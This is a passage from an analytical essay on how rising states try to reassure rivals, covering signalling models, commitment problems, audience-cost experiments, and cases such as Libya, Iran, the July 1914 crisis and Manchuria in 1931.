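The proof about sunk costs depends on the assumption that a war would hurt both types of A equally, which gives a restrained A no additional reason to want peace. That assumption may be wrong, because a restrained A might value trade, joint projects or friendly relations with B far more than an aggressive A does.

Suppose a restrained A values peace by an additional 120, which it would lose in a war. It would then give up as much as 130 to prevent an attack. An aggressive A would still give up no more than 110, so a sacrifice between those amounts would separate them. Separation returns whenever the additional value of peace to a restrained A exceeds the value of dominance to an aggressive one. The signal would still require a large sacrifice, since a restrained A would have to give up at least 110 of the 130 it gained.

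This also explains why Kydd reaches a more hopeful result. Kydd's theory relies on trustworthy players being more willing than others to take risks for cooperation, but in Patell and Guest's model the restrained type gains too little from peace to be more willing.

Both models follow the same rule, which compares two ratios. The first is what an aggressive type gains from being believed divided by what a restrained type gains. The second is what an aggressive type loses by taking the step divided by what a restrained type loses. If a sender can choose a step of any size, some step will separate the types as long as the first ratio is no larger than the second.

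| Case | Aggressive gain ÷ restrained gain | Aggressive cost ÷ restrained cost | Can a step separate the types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kydd's game, t = 1/3, prize of 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| The same game, prize of 10 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Patell and Guest, sunk cost | 11 | 1 | No |
| The same model, peace worth an additional 120 to a restrained A | 0.85 | 1 | Yes |

In Kydd's game, the cost ratio is above 1 because only a restrained player can end up glad to have cooperated. At t = 1/3, a step of size α has an expected cost of α/3 to a restrained player and α to an aggressive one. In Patell and Guest's model, the sacrifice costs both types the same amount, and its only benefit to either is B's trust.

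A sacrifice can regain its meaning if it hurts an aggressive sender much more than a restrained one. Yoder and Haynes describe this as the usual argument for arms cuts, which limit a state's ability to attack and so matter less to a state with no wish to expand. The argument fails for A's tanks because, if A keeps its decisive option, it loses about as much by scrapping them whether it is aggressive or restrained. Giving up part of the decisive option would hurt an aggressive A more, because that part is worth most to a state that means to use it.

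It is hard to say how often a restrained state values peace more than an aggressive state values dominance, and B can't observe either value directly. The condition seems plausible in a dispute over a border district, which may be worth less than years of trade. It is harder to meet when the option would settle the whole contest, because a more powerful option makes dominance more attractive to an aggressive state without giving a restrained state more reason to value peace.

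Patell and Guest's model also allows only a choice between war and waiting. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, Yoder (2019) finds that a declining state can adopt limited containment short of war, which weakens a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation. An aggressive rising state then meets some opposition whatever it does, so it gains less by pretending.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder let a rising state choose how far to challenge its rival, and let the rival choose any response from inaction to full-scale war. In their model, having limited responses available prevents war, and the rising state can credibly reveal its preferences by holding back. One likely reason is that a state facing only harassment has less to fear from revealing its aims, so an aggressive one may take what it can now rather than feign restraint. A decisive option makes it harder to induce an aggressive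 state to act early, because anything A could seize today has to compete with a prize of 100 later. Containment would have to make that prize much smaller or much less likely.

### How much reassurance is enough?

B only needs to think that waiting is less dangerous than fighting, even if it isn't certain that A is restrained. So far we have also assumed that B is certain A will get the decisive option, but a real rival seldom would be. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt whether such an option is possible, whether A is on course to get it, and whether A would want to use it.

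These doubts are easy to add to the model. Let p be the probability that the option arrives. B will attack only if

p × (1 − t) × L > c

The left-hand side is B's expected loss from waiting, and the right-hand side is the loss from war. B will therefore wait if its trust is at least 1 − c/(pL). The table again uses L = 100 and c = 10. Its last column shows how strong a signal B would need if its trust started at 0.4.

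| Chance that the option arrives | Trust B needs in order to wait | How many times likelier a restrained A must be to send the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0 | No signal needed |

If B is sure that the option will arrive, almost no ordinary gesture will be enough. If B thinks the chance is 20%, an act will be enough even if a restrained A is only one and a half times as likely to perform it as an unrestrained A. A sunk cost of the kind analysed above would still fail, because it doesn't raise B's trust. But B may have other evidence, and at 20% even weak evidence can be enough to prevent war.

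A penalty can also be enough to make B wait even if it is too small to deter every aggressive state. Suppose B thinks an aggressive A's gain from dominance is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 200. A penalty of 60 would then deter 30% of aggressive states. With trust at 0.4 and a 20% chance that the option arrives, B's expected loss without the penalty is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12, so it attacks. With the penalty, the expected loss falls to 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 8.4, so it waits. The same penalty achieved nothing when B was certain that the gain was 100 and that the option would arrive.

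Patell and Guest add that B may expect A's advantage to be temporary. If B thinks it will catch up in ten years, A's restraint has to last only that long. Under the same threshold, if B were sure that A was restrained now, it could accept up to a 10% chance that A would become aggressive by the time the option arrived.

These results depend heavily on how much B has to lose. If B expected to lose 1,000 instead of 100, it would need trust of 0.99 to wait when the option was certain to arrive, and 0.95 when the chance was 20%. It would wait without any trust only if the chance was 1% or less. Patell and Guest are concerned with threats to a country's survival, where such a large loss is realistic. Uncertainty about the option makes their strategy easier, but it may still be difficult.

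A gesture of restraint may also change B's estimate of p, the chance that the option will arrive. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States tightened its rules on secret AI weapons to reassure its rivals, they might conclude that such weapons were close. Suppose B's trust is 0.4 and its estimate of p is 15%. Its expected loss is 9, so it waits. A then makes a gesture that raises B's trust to 0.67 but also raises its estimate of p to 35%. The expected loss rises to nearly 12, so B attacks even though it trusts A more. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such measures would probably outweigh this risk, because new rules are weak evidence that a decisive weapon is near.

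## Why stronger parties make weaker assurances

A sender can be entirely sincere and still fail to reassure its rival. This becomes more likely as the sender grows stronger.

The economist Thomas Schelling described part of the problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Someone who hears "one more step and I shoot" has a reason to stop only if stopping will prevent the shot. So whoever makes a threat must also give an assurance that they won't harm the other side if it complies or holds back. Schelling added that some assurances are easier to believe than others. A state that tells its rival to stay behind a border can show good faith by leaving it alone in the meantime, but one that tells its rival to retreat a mile can't show in advance that it won't demand a second mile, unless it has a long record of keeping its word.

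In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the Cold War led scholars to neglect this point. The United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, so each could easily believe that the other would hold back if it did the same. Since the Soviet collapse, the United States has been able to punish most countries at little risk to itself, and they can no longer take its restraint for granted.

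### Promises that their makers will want to break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon showed that two sides may be unable to keep a peace that both prefer to war, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. In Fearon's example, each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk death in a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can convincingly promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

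States are in a similar position when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability f if it attacked first and s if B did, and war would cost A an amount a and B an amount b. A prefers its share to attacking if the share is at least f − a. B prefers what is left to attacking if A's share is no more than s + b. A division that satisfies both exists only if

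f − s ≤ a + b

If f is 0.7, s is 0.4 and war costs each side 0.1, A needs at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.5, so no peaceful division is stable. If whoever attacks first is certain to win, f − s is 1, and peace requires the combined costs of war to at least equal the value of everything in dispute.

If only A has a decisive weapon and B can't destroy it, A wins no matter who moves first, so neither side gains by hurrying. But A will settle for no less than 0.9.

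A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B have something worth 1 to divide this year and the same again next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A is growing stronger, so B would win a war with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.2 next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to B and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. Both would do better with a deal that gave B 1.6 over the two years and A 0.4. Even if B took everything this year, A would have to leave B 0.6 next year to complete the deal. But by then B could get only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so A would have no reason to leave B more than 0.1. B therefore attacks, because it can expect at most 1.1 from peace and 1.5 from fighting now.

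A is sincere when it offers the deal. It would gladly sign a contract that forced it to keep the deal, because that would save it from a war. But it can't bind itself now to what it will do once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If B's chance of winning fell only from 0.8 to 0.7, B could get 0.6 next year by fighting, so A would have to leave it that much and the deal would hold.

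Powell (2006) concludes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power underlie preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power. Powell's examples of the last include the dispute over Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis. A receiver may refuse even a modest concession if making it would leave the sender strong enough to demand more.

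### Sincere today, aggressive later

The commitment problem persists because governments and their aims change. If A were certain to remain restrained, it would leave B alone however strong A became.

Suppose B knows that A is restrained now and will acquire a decisive option in ten years. Let q be the probability that A will have become aggressive by then. With c and L still standing for B's losses from war and from domination, B holds back only if

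q ≤ c / L

With the earlier losses of 10 and 100, this is the 10% limit given above. A 2% chance of change each year exceeds the limit over ten years, because it adds up to about 18%. To stay within the limit, the yearly chance must be no more than about 1%. If A changed leaders three times in that period, each new leader would need a nearly 97% chance of being restrained.

B must also allow for doubt about A's present type. If its trust is 0.95, it can accept a q of only about 5%.

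Yoder cites a related argument by Fearon about tying hands. A leader who makes a pledge in a short crisis is personally tied to it and will probably still be in office when the time comes to keep it, but a promise of restraint often has to last for decades, under later leaders who did not make it.

As A grows stronger, it can do more harm to a rival that trusts it, which raises L, but it also becomes more dangerous to fight, which raises c. B may therefore believe A's assurances less and still be more inclined to give way.

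### Why looking tough is easier

Yoder compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to convince its rival that it will fight. Reassurance is usually harder, for three reasons.

Rising states have reason to hide hostile aims, since revealing them would provoke opposition while these states are still weak. This makes their assurances harder to believe, but growing power makes their threats more credible. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing when it is stronger. One that is unwilling has little reason to bluff, because it can back down now and get a better deal later. Yoder warns against overstating the problem with assurances. In formal models, rising states can still send signals informative enough to prevent full-scale preventive war between states with compatible aims, though often not enough to prevent lesser conflict.

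Signaling restraint also puts honest senders at risk. A resolute state loses nothing by publicly promising to fight, because it intends to, and any weapons it buys to prove its resolve will be useful in the war. A restrained state makes itself vulnerable by cutting its forces, so it may signal too little to be believed.

Yoder finds the same difficulty in trade. In the late 19th century, the United States kept its tariffs high while Britain maintained an open international economy. British observers could not easily tell whether Americans opposed that system or were happy to let Britain bear its cost.

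Finally, observers may not know which issue a state's behaviour concerns. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's claims in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. Some of these threaten the United States much more than others, so China gains by stressing the least threatening. In the 1930s, Nazi Germany similarly claimed that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans. Good behaviour can also mislead. A rising state may cooperate on the issue its rival cares about most only because it is using its limited resources elsewhere.

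States bargaining over known disputes have more reason to be honest about their priorities. In the 1960s, the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

### Do leaders pay for breaking assurances?

A penalty for breaking a promise could help with both the commitment problem and changing intentions, as long as future leaders would face it too. Researchers have looked for such penalties in both domestic and international politics.

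Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), asked 2,226 Americans to judge how a president had handled a foreign invasion. The president had either threatened to send troops or promised to stay out, and then either followed through or did not. In some versions, a president who changed course cited new information and the agreement of military experts.

| President's statement | President's action | Approval | Approval when citing new information |
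|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stays out | 51% | Not applicable |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Stays out | 29% | 65% |
| Will send troops if the attack continues | Sends troops | 53% | Not applicable |
| Will stay out | Sends troops | 41% | 51% |

Abandoning a threat lowered the president's approval by 22 percentage points, and breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12. Citing new information removed nearly all of the 12-point drop. This weakens assurances, because a leader who wants to break one can usually find some new information to cite.

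The penalty may not be reliable. In *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. They again found that the public punished presidents for abandoning threats, but no penalty for breaking a promise to stay out. *Promises or policies?* (2014), a study of trade agreements, suggests a possible reason. It found that learning a leader had broken an agreement affected only people who had no opinion on trade policy. If people judge military promises the same way, a public that favours confrontation will not punish a leader for choosing it.

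Foreign opinion may be a stronger check. In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) surveyed 1,515 American adults about an imagined military build-up by either China or Japan. Takei told half of them that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated, from 1 to 4, how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments.

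The reminder lowered China's rating by 0.40 and Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who were likely to believe future commitments fell by 18 percentage points for China and by 5 points for Japan, though the fall for Japan could have been due to chance. Americans therefore seem to judge broken promises more harshly when a rival breaks them.

The effects were much less consistent on other measures, such as trust in the government and willingness to work with it. Only three of the eight results were statistically significant, and China did not suffer more than Japan. Takei also notes that the experiment does not show whether the prospect of losing credibility makes a promise more believable.

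The threat of losing approval or credibility might keep a leader from breaking a minor agreement, but it would be a weak deterrent if breaking the agreement would let the leader settle the whole contest.

### Testing the effect of strength

Cebul and colleagues tested the effects of power and past restraint. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkaku Islands. China promised peaceful relations, but threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused.

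Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. They also read about a 2020 agreement between China and Vietnam to divide another group of islands. In one version China had kept the agreement, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

The respondents then judged how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces even if the United States gave way. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it whatever the consequences. The table shows how each change in the story affected the average answers, before adjusting for respondents' characteristics.

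| Change in the story | Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | Resolve to resist (four-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is militarily superior | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | −0.01, not significant | +0.34 | −0.29 |

In the experiment, greater strength made China's assurances less believable, as the theory predicts. But it increased belief in the threat about twice as much as it reduced belief in the assurances, so on balance respondents became more willing to give way. The experiment therefore does not show that strength makes coercion fail.

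Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could be a net disadvantage for a state whose threats everyone already believes, because it would add little to the credibility of those threats while still damaging the state's assurances. That is plausible, but they did not test it. The typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so the threat could still have become much more convincing.

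The effect of strength on assurances was also small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in respondents' answers. A record of restraint had a larger effect and did not weaken the threat. In statistical simulations, such a record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

Takei notes that this result is hard to interpret because the China that broke its agreement had also behaved more aggressively. Respondents may have been reacting to the aggression and not to the broken promise. Takei's own experiment avoided this problem by keeping the military build-up the same in both versions.

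According to Cebul and colleagues, a record of restraint can help by suggesting that a state's aims are limited and by giving the state something to lose if it breaks its word. They cite the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then made a series of treaties to reassure Germany's neighbours. This helped prevent an alliance between France and Russia for several decades.

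A decisive option makes a state's reputation for restraint less reassuring. Its past restraint may only show how it behaved when others could still punish it, and a state that expects to win outright has less use for a good reputation. Cebul and colleagues accept that reputation solves a commitment problem only if losing it would do the state enough harm.

### Why do weak states resist?

In 2010, the political scientist Todd Sechser offered another explanation of why weak states defy strong ones. He argued that a weak state resists to gain a reputation for toughness, which may discourage further demands, so fighting can make sense even if the state expects to lose. Fearon had made a similar argument about small states and groups such as Finland and the Chechens, which may fight losing wars to show that they are hard to subjugate.

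In a later study of actual disputes, Sechser found that targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had attacked them before or could project power over long distances. Each of these traits makes further demands more likely.

Sechser argues that resistance is worthwhile because it may change the challenger's later behaviour. Cebul and colleagues accept that targets fear further demands, but think the reason for resisting is simpler. If the challenger will come back for more whatever the target does, giving way gains the target nothing, and it may as well defend what it has.

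Sechser's data fit both accounts and, as Sechser acknowledged, could not show directly what targets believed. The China experiment measured beliefs, but its respondents were citizens of a superpower, so it is weak evidence about small states. Cebul and colleagues' explanation seems more convincing when the challenger has a decisive option, because a reputation for toughness is useful only to a state that survives to face another demand.

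### The assurance dilemma

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18, 29 or 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count them. Pauly attributes many such failures to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more believable also make its promise not to punish less believable. Success rates alone can't establish this, since targets that are ready to give way may do so before anyone issues a threat.

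Pauly identifies three reasons why a target may expect punishment even if it complies, and suggests a remedy for each.

| Why the target expects punishment anyway | What the coercing state can do |
|---|---|
| It faces several demands and may satisfy only some of them | Separate the demands, so that a partial concession brings some relief |
| Several states can punish it, and they want different things | Show that it can control the others |
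| Conceding would reveal misconduct and invite new threats | Show the target what it already knows |

Iraq provides direct evidence of such fears. Cebul and colleagues cite a record of Tariq Aziz, a senior Iraqi minister, complaining about United Nations weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. Aziz said that raising Iraq's compliance from 20% to 70% would bring no reward, and that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack whether it complied or not. Fear of regime change was not the only influence on Iraqi decisions. Some evidence suggests that Saddam Hussein also expected other powers to restrain the United States.

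### Libya

In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme, which was still at an early stage. According to Cebul and colleagues, before dismantling the programme he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. His requests are good evidence that he feared it would. The United States and its partners had also intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya that October, so admitting to the programme revealed less than it would have before the interception.

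Sanctions had hurt Libya's economy for years, the programme was making slow progress, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. These pressures help to explain why Gaddafi wanted an agreement, and the assurances help to explain why he thought he could survive one.

In 2011, the United States and its allies intervened against Gaddafi's government during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. Cebul and colleagues write that the United States arguably broke its assurances. Its defenders can reply that it acted to protect civilians under a United Nations mandate, not because of the earlier nuclear dispute.

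That distinction offers little comfort to a country considering a similar deal. The officials who reassured Gaddafi may have been sincere, but eight years later a new president faced a different situation. In March 2011, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment with Iran's refusal to give up its own. Nobody can know whether Libya would have had a nuclear weapon by 2011 if it had continued its program, or whether one would have saved Gaddafi.

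### Iran

Iran nevertheless agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Pauly (2024) argues in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* that the bargaining over Iran's programme shows how assurances can make coercion work.

The terms fit this explanation. The United States lifted sanctions related to the nuclear programme but kept others over terrorism and human rights, so Iran could get some relief without settling every dispute. But there were other reasons for a deal, and it is hard to say how much the assurances added to them. Sanctions on oil and banking had badly damaged Iran's economy, Iranians had elected a president in 2013, Hassan Rouhani, who promised to improve relations with the West, and the United States had stopped insisting that Iran end all enrichment.

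In May 2018, President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits. Trump objected that some of those limits would expire and that the agreement didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. After the withdrawal, his administration demanded restrictions on the missiles and an end to that support. The United States may have been sincere in 2015, but the withdrawal showed that one administration could not bind the next.

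Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites later that month. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

These attacks gave Iranians more reason to doubt that negotiating would protect them. They also illustrate the problem of facing more than one coercer, since an American promise could protect Iran from Israel only if the United States was able and willing to restrain its ally. But they don't show what would have happened if Iran had kept to the 2015 limits, because it had stopped doing so six years before the first attack.

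The commitment problem is another possible explanation. Iran had long said that it did not want a nuclear weapon, while building up its ability to make one. The Israeli government said that it attacked in 2025 to prevent Iran from getting a bomb. On that account, Israel attacked because it did not trust Iran to remain without nuclear weapons, and Iran's assurances had failed along with those of the United States.

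## When the negotiator does not control those who could strike

An American president could not bind later presidents to the nuclear agreement with Iran. Leaders may also be unable to bind people who serve alongside them. A general, a garrison or an intelligence agency may be able to attack without the negotiators' consent, so a rival that trusts the negotiators completely may still be in danger.

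Suppose A's leader is restrained with probability t. Let q now stand for the probability that a faction will use A's decisive option even if the leader is restrained. An aggressive leader would use it for certain. B is safe only if the leader is restrained and the faction does nothing, which has a probability of t × (1 − q), so B's risk is

1 − t(1 − q)

Suppose B can tolerate a risk of 0.2. If q is 0.3, the risk is 0.3 even when B is certain that the leader is restrained, so no proof of the leader's good intentions is enough. If q is 0.1, t × 0.9 must be at least 0.8, so B's trust in the leader must be at least about 0.89. The last column of the table assumes that B's trust starts at 0.4.

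| Chance that the faction acts (q) | Trust in the leader that B needs | How many times likelier a restrained leader must be to send the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 12 |
| 15% | 0.94 | 24 |
| 20% | 1 | No signal short of proof is enough |
| 30% | Out of reach | No signal is enough |

With the earlier losses of 10 from war and 100 from domination, B would tolerate a risk of only 10%, so a 10% chance that the faction acts would leave no room for risk from any other source.

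Once B trusts the leader, evidence about the faction is worth more than further evidence about the leader. If t is 0.95 and q is 0.3, B's risk is about 0.34. Proving beyond doubt that the leader is restrained would lower it only to 0.30, while cutting q to 0.1 would lower it to about 0.15.

The calculation treats the leader's type and the faction's behaviour as independent, but a faction may strike because the leader is making peace. Suppose a generous offer raises B's trust in the leader from 0.8 to 0.95 but also alarms the faction, raising q from 0.05 to 0.25. B's risk then rises from 0.24 to about 0.29, even though B is right to trust the leader more.

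Many factions that can't use a decisive option themselves can still wreck an agreement, start a fight that others will finish, or make an honest leader look like a liar.

### Promises that others refuse to keep

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the groups at home whose approval they need. He distinguished voluntary defection, when a negotiator chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, when the negotiator wants to keep it but can't get it approved at home. For example, President Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate refused to ratify it.

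Putnam assumes that a deal must fall within the win-set, the range of agreements that domestic groups would accept. A smaller win-set raises the risk of involuntary defection. Iida (1996) modeled this formally in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* and found that uncertainty about what domestic groups want is crucial to explaining failed ratification. If both negotiators knew exactly what a parliament would accept, they would have little reason to sign something it would reject.

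Involuntary defection is much more dangerous when the people who object to a commitment have weapons than when they have votes. A parliament usually approves or rejects the commitment before the other side has relaxed its defenses. A garrison may not show whether it will comply until afterwards, and it follows no procedure that a foreign government can observe.

### Violence as evidence against the leader

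Extremists may attack during peace talks to discredit the moderates on their own side. Kydd and Walter (2002) modelled this tactic in *Sabotaging the Peace*. In their model, a government is unsure whether the moderates it negotiates with are sincere and whether they are strong enough to control their extremists. It can see whether an attack takes place, but not how hard the moderates tried to stop it. The model predicts that attacks do the most damage to the talks when the government believes the moderates are strong.

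Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the government thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the moderates' leader is sincere. If the leader is sincere, the probability of an attack is 0.2 if the leader is strong and 0.7 if the leader is weak. An insincere leader makes little effort to prevent an attack, so the probability is 0.8 whether the leader is strong or weak.

| | Trust after an attack | Trust after a quiet period |
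|---|---|---|
| Strong leader | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Weak leader | 0.67 | 0.78 |

An attack nearly halves trust in a strong leader and hardly changes trust in a weak one. But the weak leader is the riskier partner, because after one attack the chance of another is 73%, compared with 58% under the strong leader. A government can tolerate that risk if it can survive the attacks. It could not if the extremists might gain a decisive option, and a weak leader's sincerity would then provide very little reassurance.

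The main evidence comes from the Israeli–Palestinian peace process. Hamas, an Islamist group opposed to the process, carried out bombings in autumn 1993, just after Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) signed the first Oslo accord, and again in 1994. The talks continued. In one poll, 75% of Israelis had expected the accord to bring more violence, and by 1994 only 35% thought the PLO could control terrorism.

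In January 1996, the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, won a Palestinian election with 88% of the vote. Hamas began a new series of bombings the next month. As Kydd and Walter explained in 2006, Israelis now thought Arafat was strong enough to crack down on Hamas, so they took the bombings as a sign that he was unwilling to. Support for the peace process fell, and in May the Labor government lost power to the more hard-line Likud party.

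The model fits this sequence, but so do other explanations. Israel had killed a leading Hamas bomb-maker that January, so Hamas may have wanted revenge. The 1996 bombings also killed many more people than those of 1993, which could have turned voters against the talks whatever they thought of Arafat. Likud's leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, won by about one percentage point, so even a small influence could have decided the election.

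Israeli leaders' early beliefs are also in dispute. Ben-Dror and Flamer found in *Missing the Spoiler* that the leaders and negotiators assumed the PLO would deal with Hamas because doing so was clearly in the PLO's interest. If that is right, the attacks of 1993 and 1994 should have shaken their trust more than they did. Perhaps the public doubted Arafat's strength while the negotiators expected it to grow.

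Kydd and Walter see the same tactic in Iran in 1979, when militants seized the American embassy in Tehran three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister, Mehdi Bazargan, met the American national security adviser. Another possible cause is that the United States had just admitted Iran's deposed shah for medical treatment, which enraged many Iranians. Bazargan could not free the hostages and resigned within days.

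### Provocation without force

An extremist may not need to attack anyone to make conflict more likely. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models an extremist who can only send a public message. The message still raises the risk of conflict, even though everyone knows what the extremist wants.

The leaders of A and B each choose to be hawkish or dovish. Each leader knows their own cost of being hawkish but not the other's. An extremist in A knows the cost to A's leader, and wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish.

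For example, suppose a leader who is dovish towards a hawkish rival loses 6, and one who is hawkish towards a dovish rival gains 2, before subtracting the cost of being hawkish. That cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Leaders with a cost below 2 are always hawkish, and those with a cost above 6 never are. The rest want to do whatever their rival does.

Without the extremist, a leader who expects the rival to be hawkish with probability p is hawkish if the cost of being so is below 2 + 4p. In equilibrium this threshold is 3.33, so each leader is hawkish a third of the time and both are dovish 44% of the time.

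The extremist provokes B only when this will turn A's leader from dovish to hawkish, since otherwise it would only make B more hostile. In this example, that happens when the cost to A's leader is between about 3.4 and 4.4. B can work this out, so it takes a provocation as a warning that A is about to become hawkish. B then becomes hawkish too, unless its own cost is above 6. A's leader, who would have been dovish without the provocation, foresees this reaction and becomes hawkish out of fear.

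The extremist's silence is also bad news, because B can infer from it that A's leader is not one of these waverers, all of whom would have kept the peace without the extremist. Overall, the chance that both leaders are dovish falls from 44% to 36%, and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11% to 18%.

The two leaders would be better off ignoring the extremist, but they can't easily agree to do so because an appeal for calm is cheap talk. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who ignores a provocation may look weak at home and lose office.

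Their result requires that a leader would lose more by being caught off guard than they would gain by exploiting a peaceful rival. This is more likely when the rival has a decisive option. If the gain is larger than the loss, a leader who fears a hawkish rival backs down, and a hawkish extremist has no influence. The result also assumes that the extremist knows the leader well. An extremist who misjudges the leader may anger B while A stays dovish.

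Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to Pakistan, where they say militants sponsored by the country's intelligence agency deliberately inflamed the conflict with India. In December 2001, such militants attacked India's parliament. India mobilised, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. Each government had reason to act this way if it expected the other to prepare for war, even if it did not believe the other wanted one.

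### July 1914: two voices from Berlin

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to its throne. Russia backed Serbia, and Germany backed Austria-Hungary. Hopes of avoiding a wider war depended partly on Germany's willingness to hold back its ally.

Berlin had shown little such willingness before. It rejected a British offer of mediation on 26 July, according to *The First World War* (Rauchensteiner, 2014). By 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had changed course. *The month that changed the world* (Martel, 2014) explains that he feared Germany would be drawn into a war for which everyone would blame Austria-Hungary and not Russia. Bethmann instructed his ambassador to advise Vienna to accept mediation, and argued that occupying Belgrade would satisfy Austrian honour. Late that evening, after news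 of Russian military preparations, he suspended the instruction.

In a memorandum to Bethmann on 29 July, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* (Moltke 1914), the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, pressed for early mobilisation against Russia and accepted that France would probably join the war. Bethmann overruled him that day. On the afternoon of 30 July, Moltke telegraphed his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, urging him to mobilise against Russia.

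The Austrian foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, compared the two messages the next morning. According to *July 31st, 1914* (2014), an entry in a day-by-day history of the war, he asked whether Moltke or Bethmann ran the government in Berlin. He decided that Moltke's message carried more weight, and the emperor approved mobilisation against Russia shortly after noon.

That afternoon, Conrad told Berlin that Austria-Hungary was only taking precautions and did not intend to declare war on Russia. Martel writes that the prospect of the two armies simply waiting on the border terrified Moltke. Moltke replied that Germany would probably begin hostilities within days and asked whether Austria-Hungary would abandon it. German plans relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so every day of waiting helped Germany's enemies.

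The effect of Moltke's telegram is easy to exaggerate. The tsar had ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, before Berchtold read the telegram. Austrian ministers also had their own objections to mediation. Berchtold told them that occupying Belgrade would achieve nothing, because Serbia would survive and attack again in two or three years. They might well have refused Bethmann's advice even if Moltke had stayed silent, but the telegram removed their main reason to take that advice seriously.

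Vienna knew that Berlin was divided, but the British and Russian governments had not seen Moltke's telegram, and on 31 July both were still asking Berlin to restrain Vienna. They could see that Austria-Hungary was not giving way, but could not tell whether Bethmann was trying and failing to persuade it or hardly trying.

Historians also dispute how restrained Bethmann was. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch 1969) quotes him as saying in 1918 that circumstances had "forced us to adopt a policy of utmost risk". A rival had reason to doubt the chancellor even if it knew nothing of Moltke.

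### Manchuria, 1931: assurances from a government that had lost control

On the night of 18 September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army, which guarded a Japanese-owned railway in Manchuria, set off an explosion on the line near the city of Mukden. They blamed Chinese troops and used the incident as a pretext to seize the city. The cabinet in Tokyo had not approved the plan, and on 19 September it decided to keep the fighting from spreading.

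The Kwantung Army widened the conflict anyway, moving into Jilin, well outside the railway zone, on 21 September. The commander of Japan's forces in Korea sent troops across the border to support it without waiting for the emperor's permission. The next day, the cabinet agreed to pay for the deployment from Korea. On 24 September, the government announced that it had no territorial ambitions in Manchuria and was pulling its troops back towards the railway.

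The Council of the League of Nations accepted similar assurances on 30 September. Its resolution, which Japan supported, noted Japan's promise to withdraw as quickly as possible, so long as Japanese citizens and their property were safe. On 8 October, the Kwantung Army bombed Jinzhou, the temporary seat of Manchuria's Chinese authorities. By 24 October, every Council member except Japan was ready to vote for a new resolution calling for withdrawal by 16 November. Japan voted against it, which defeated it because the Council needed unanimity.

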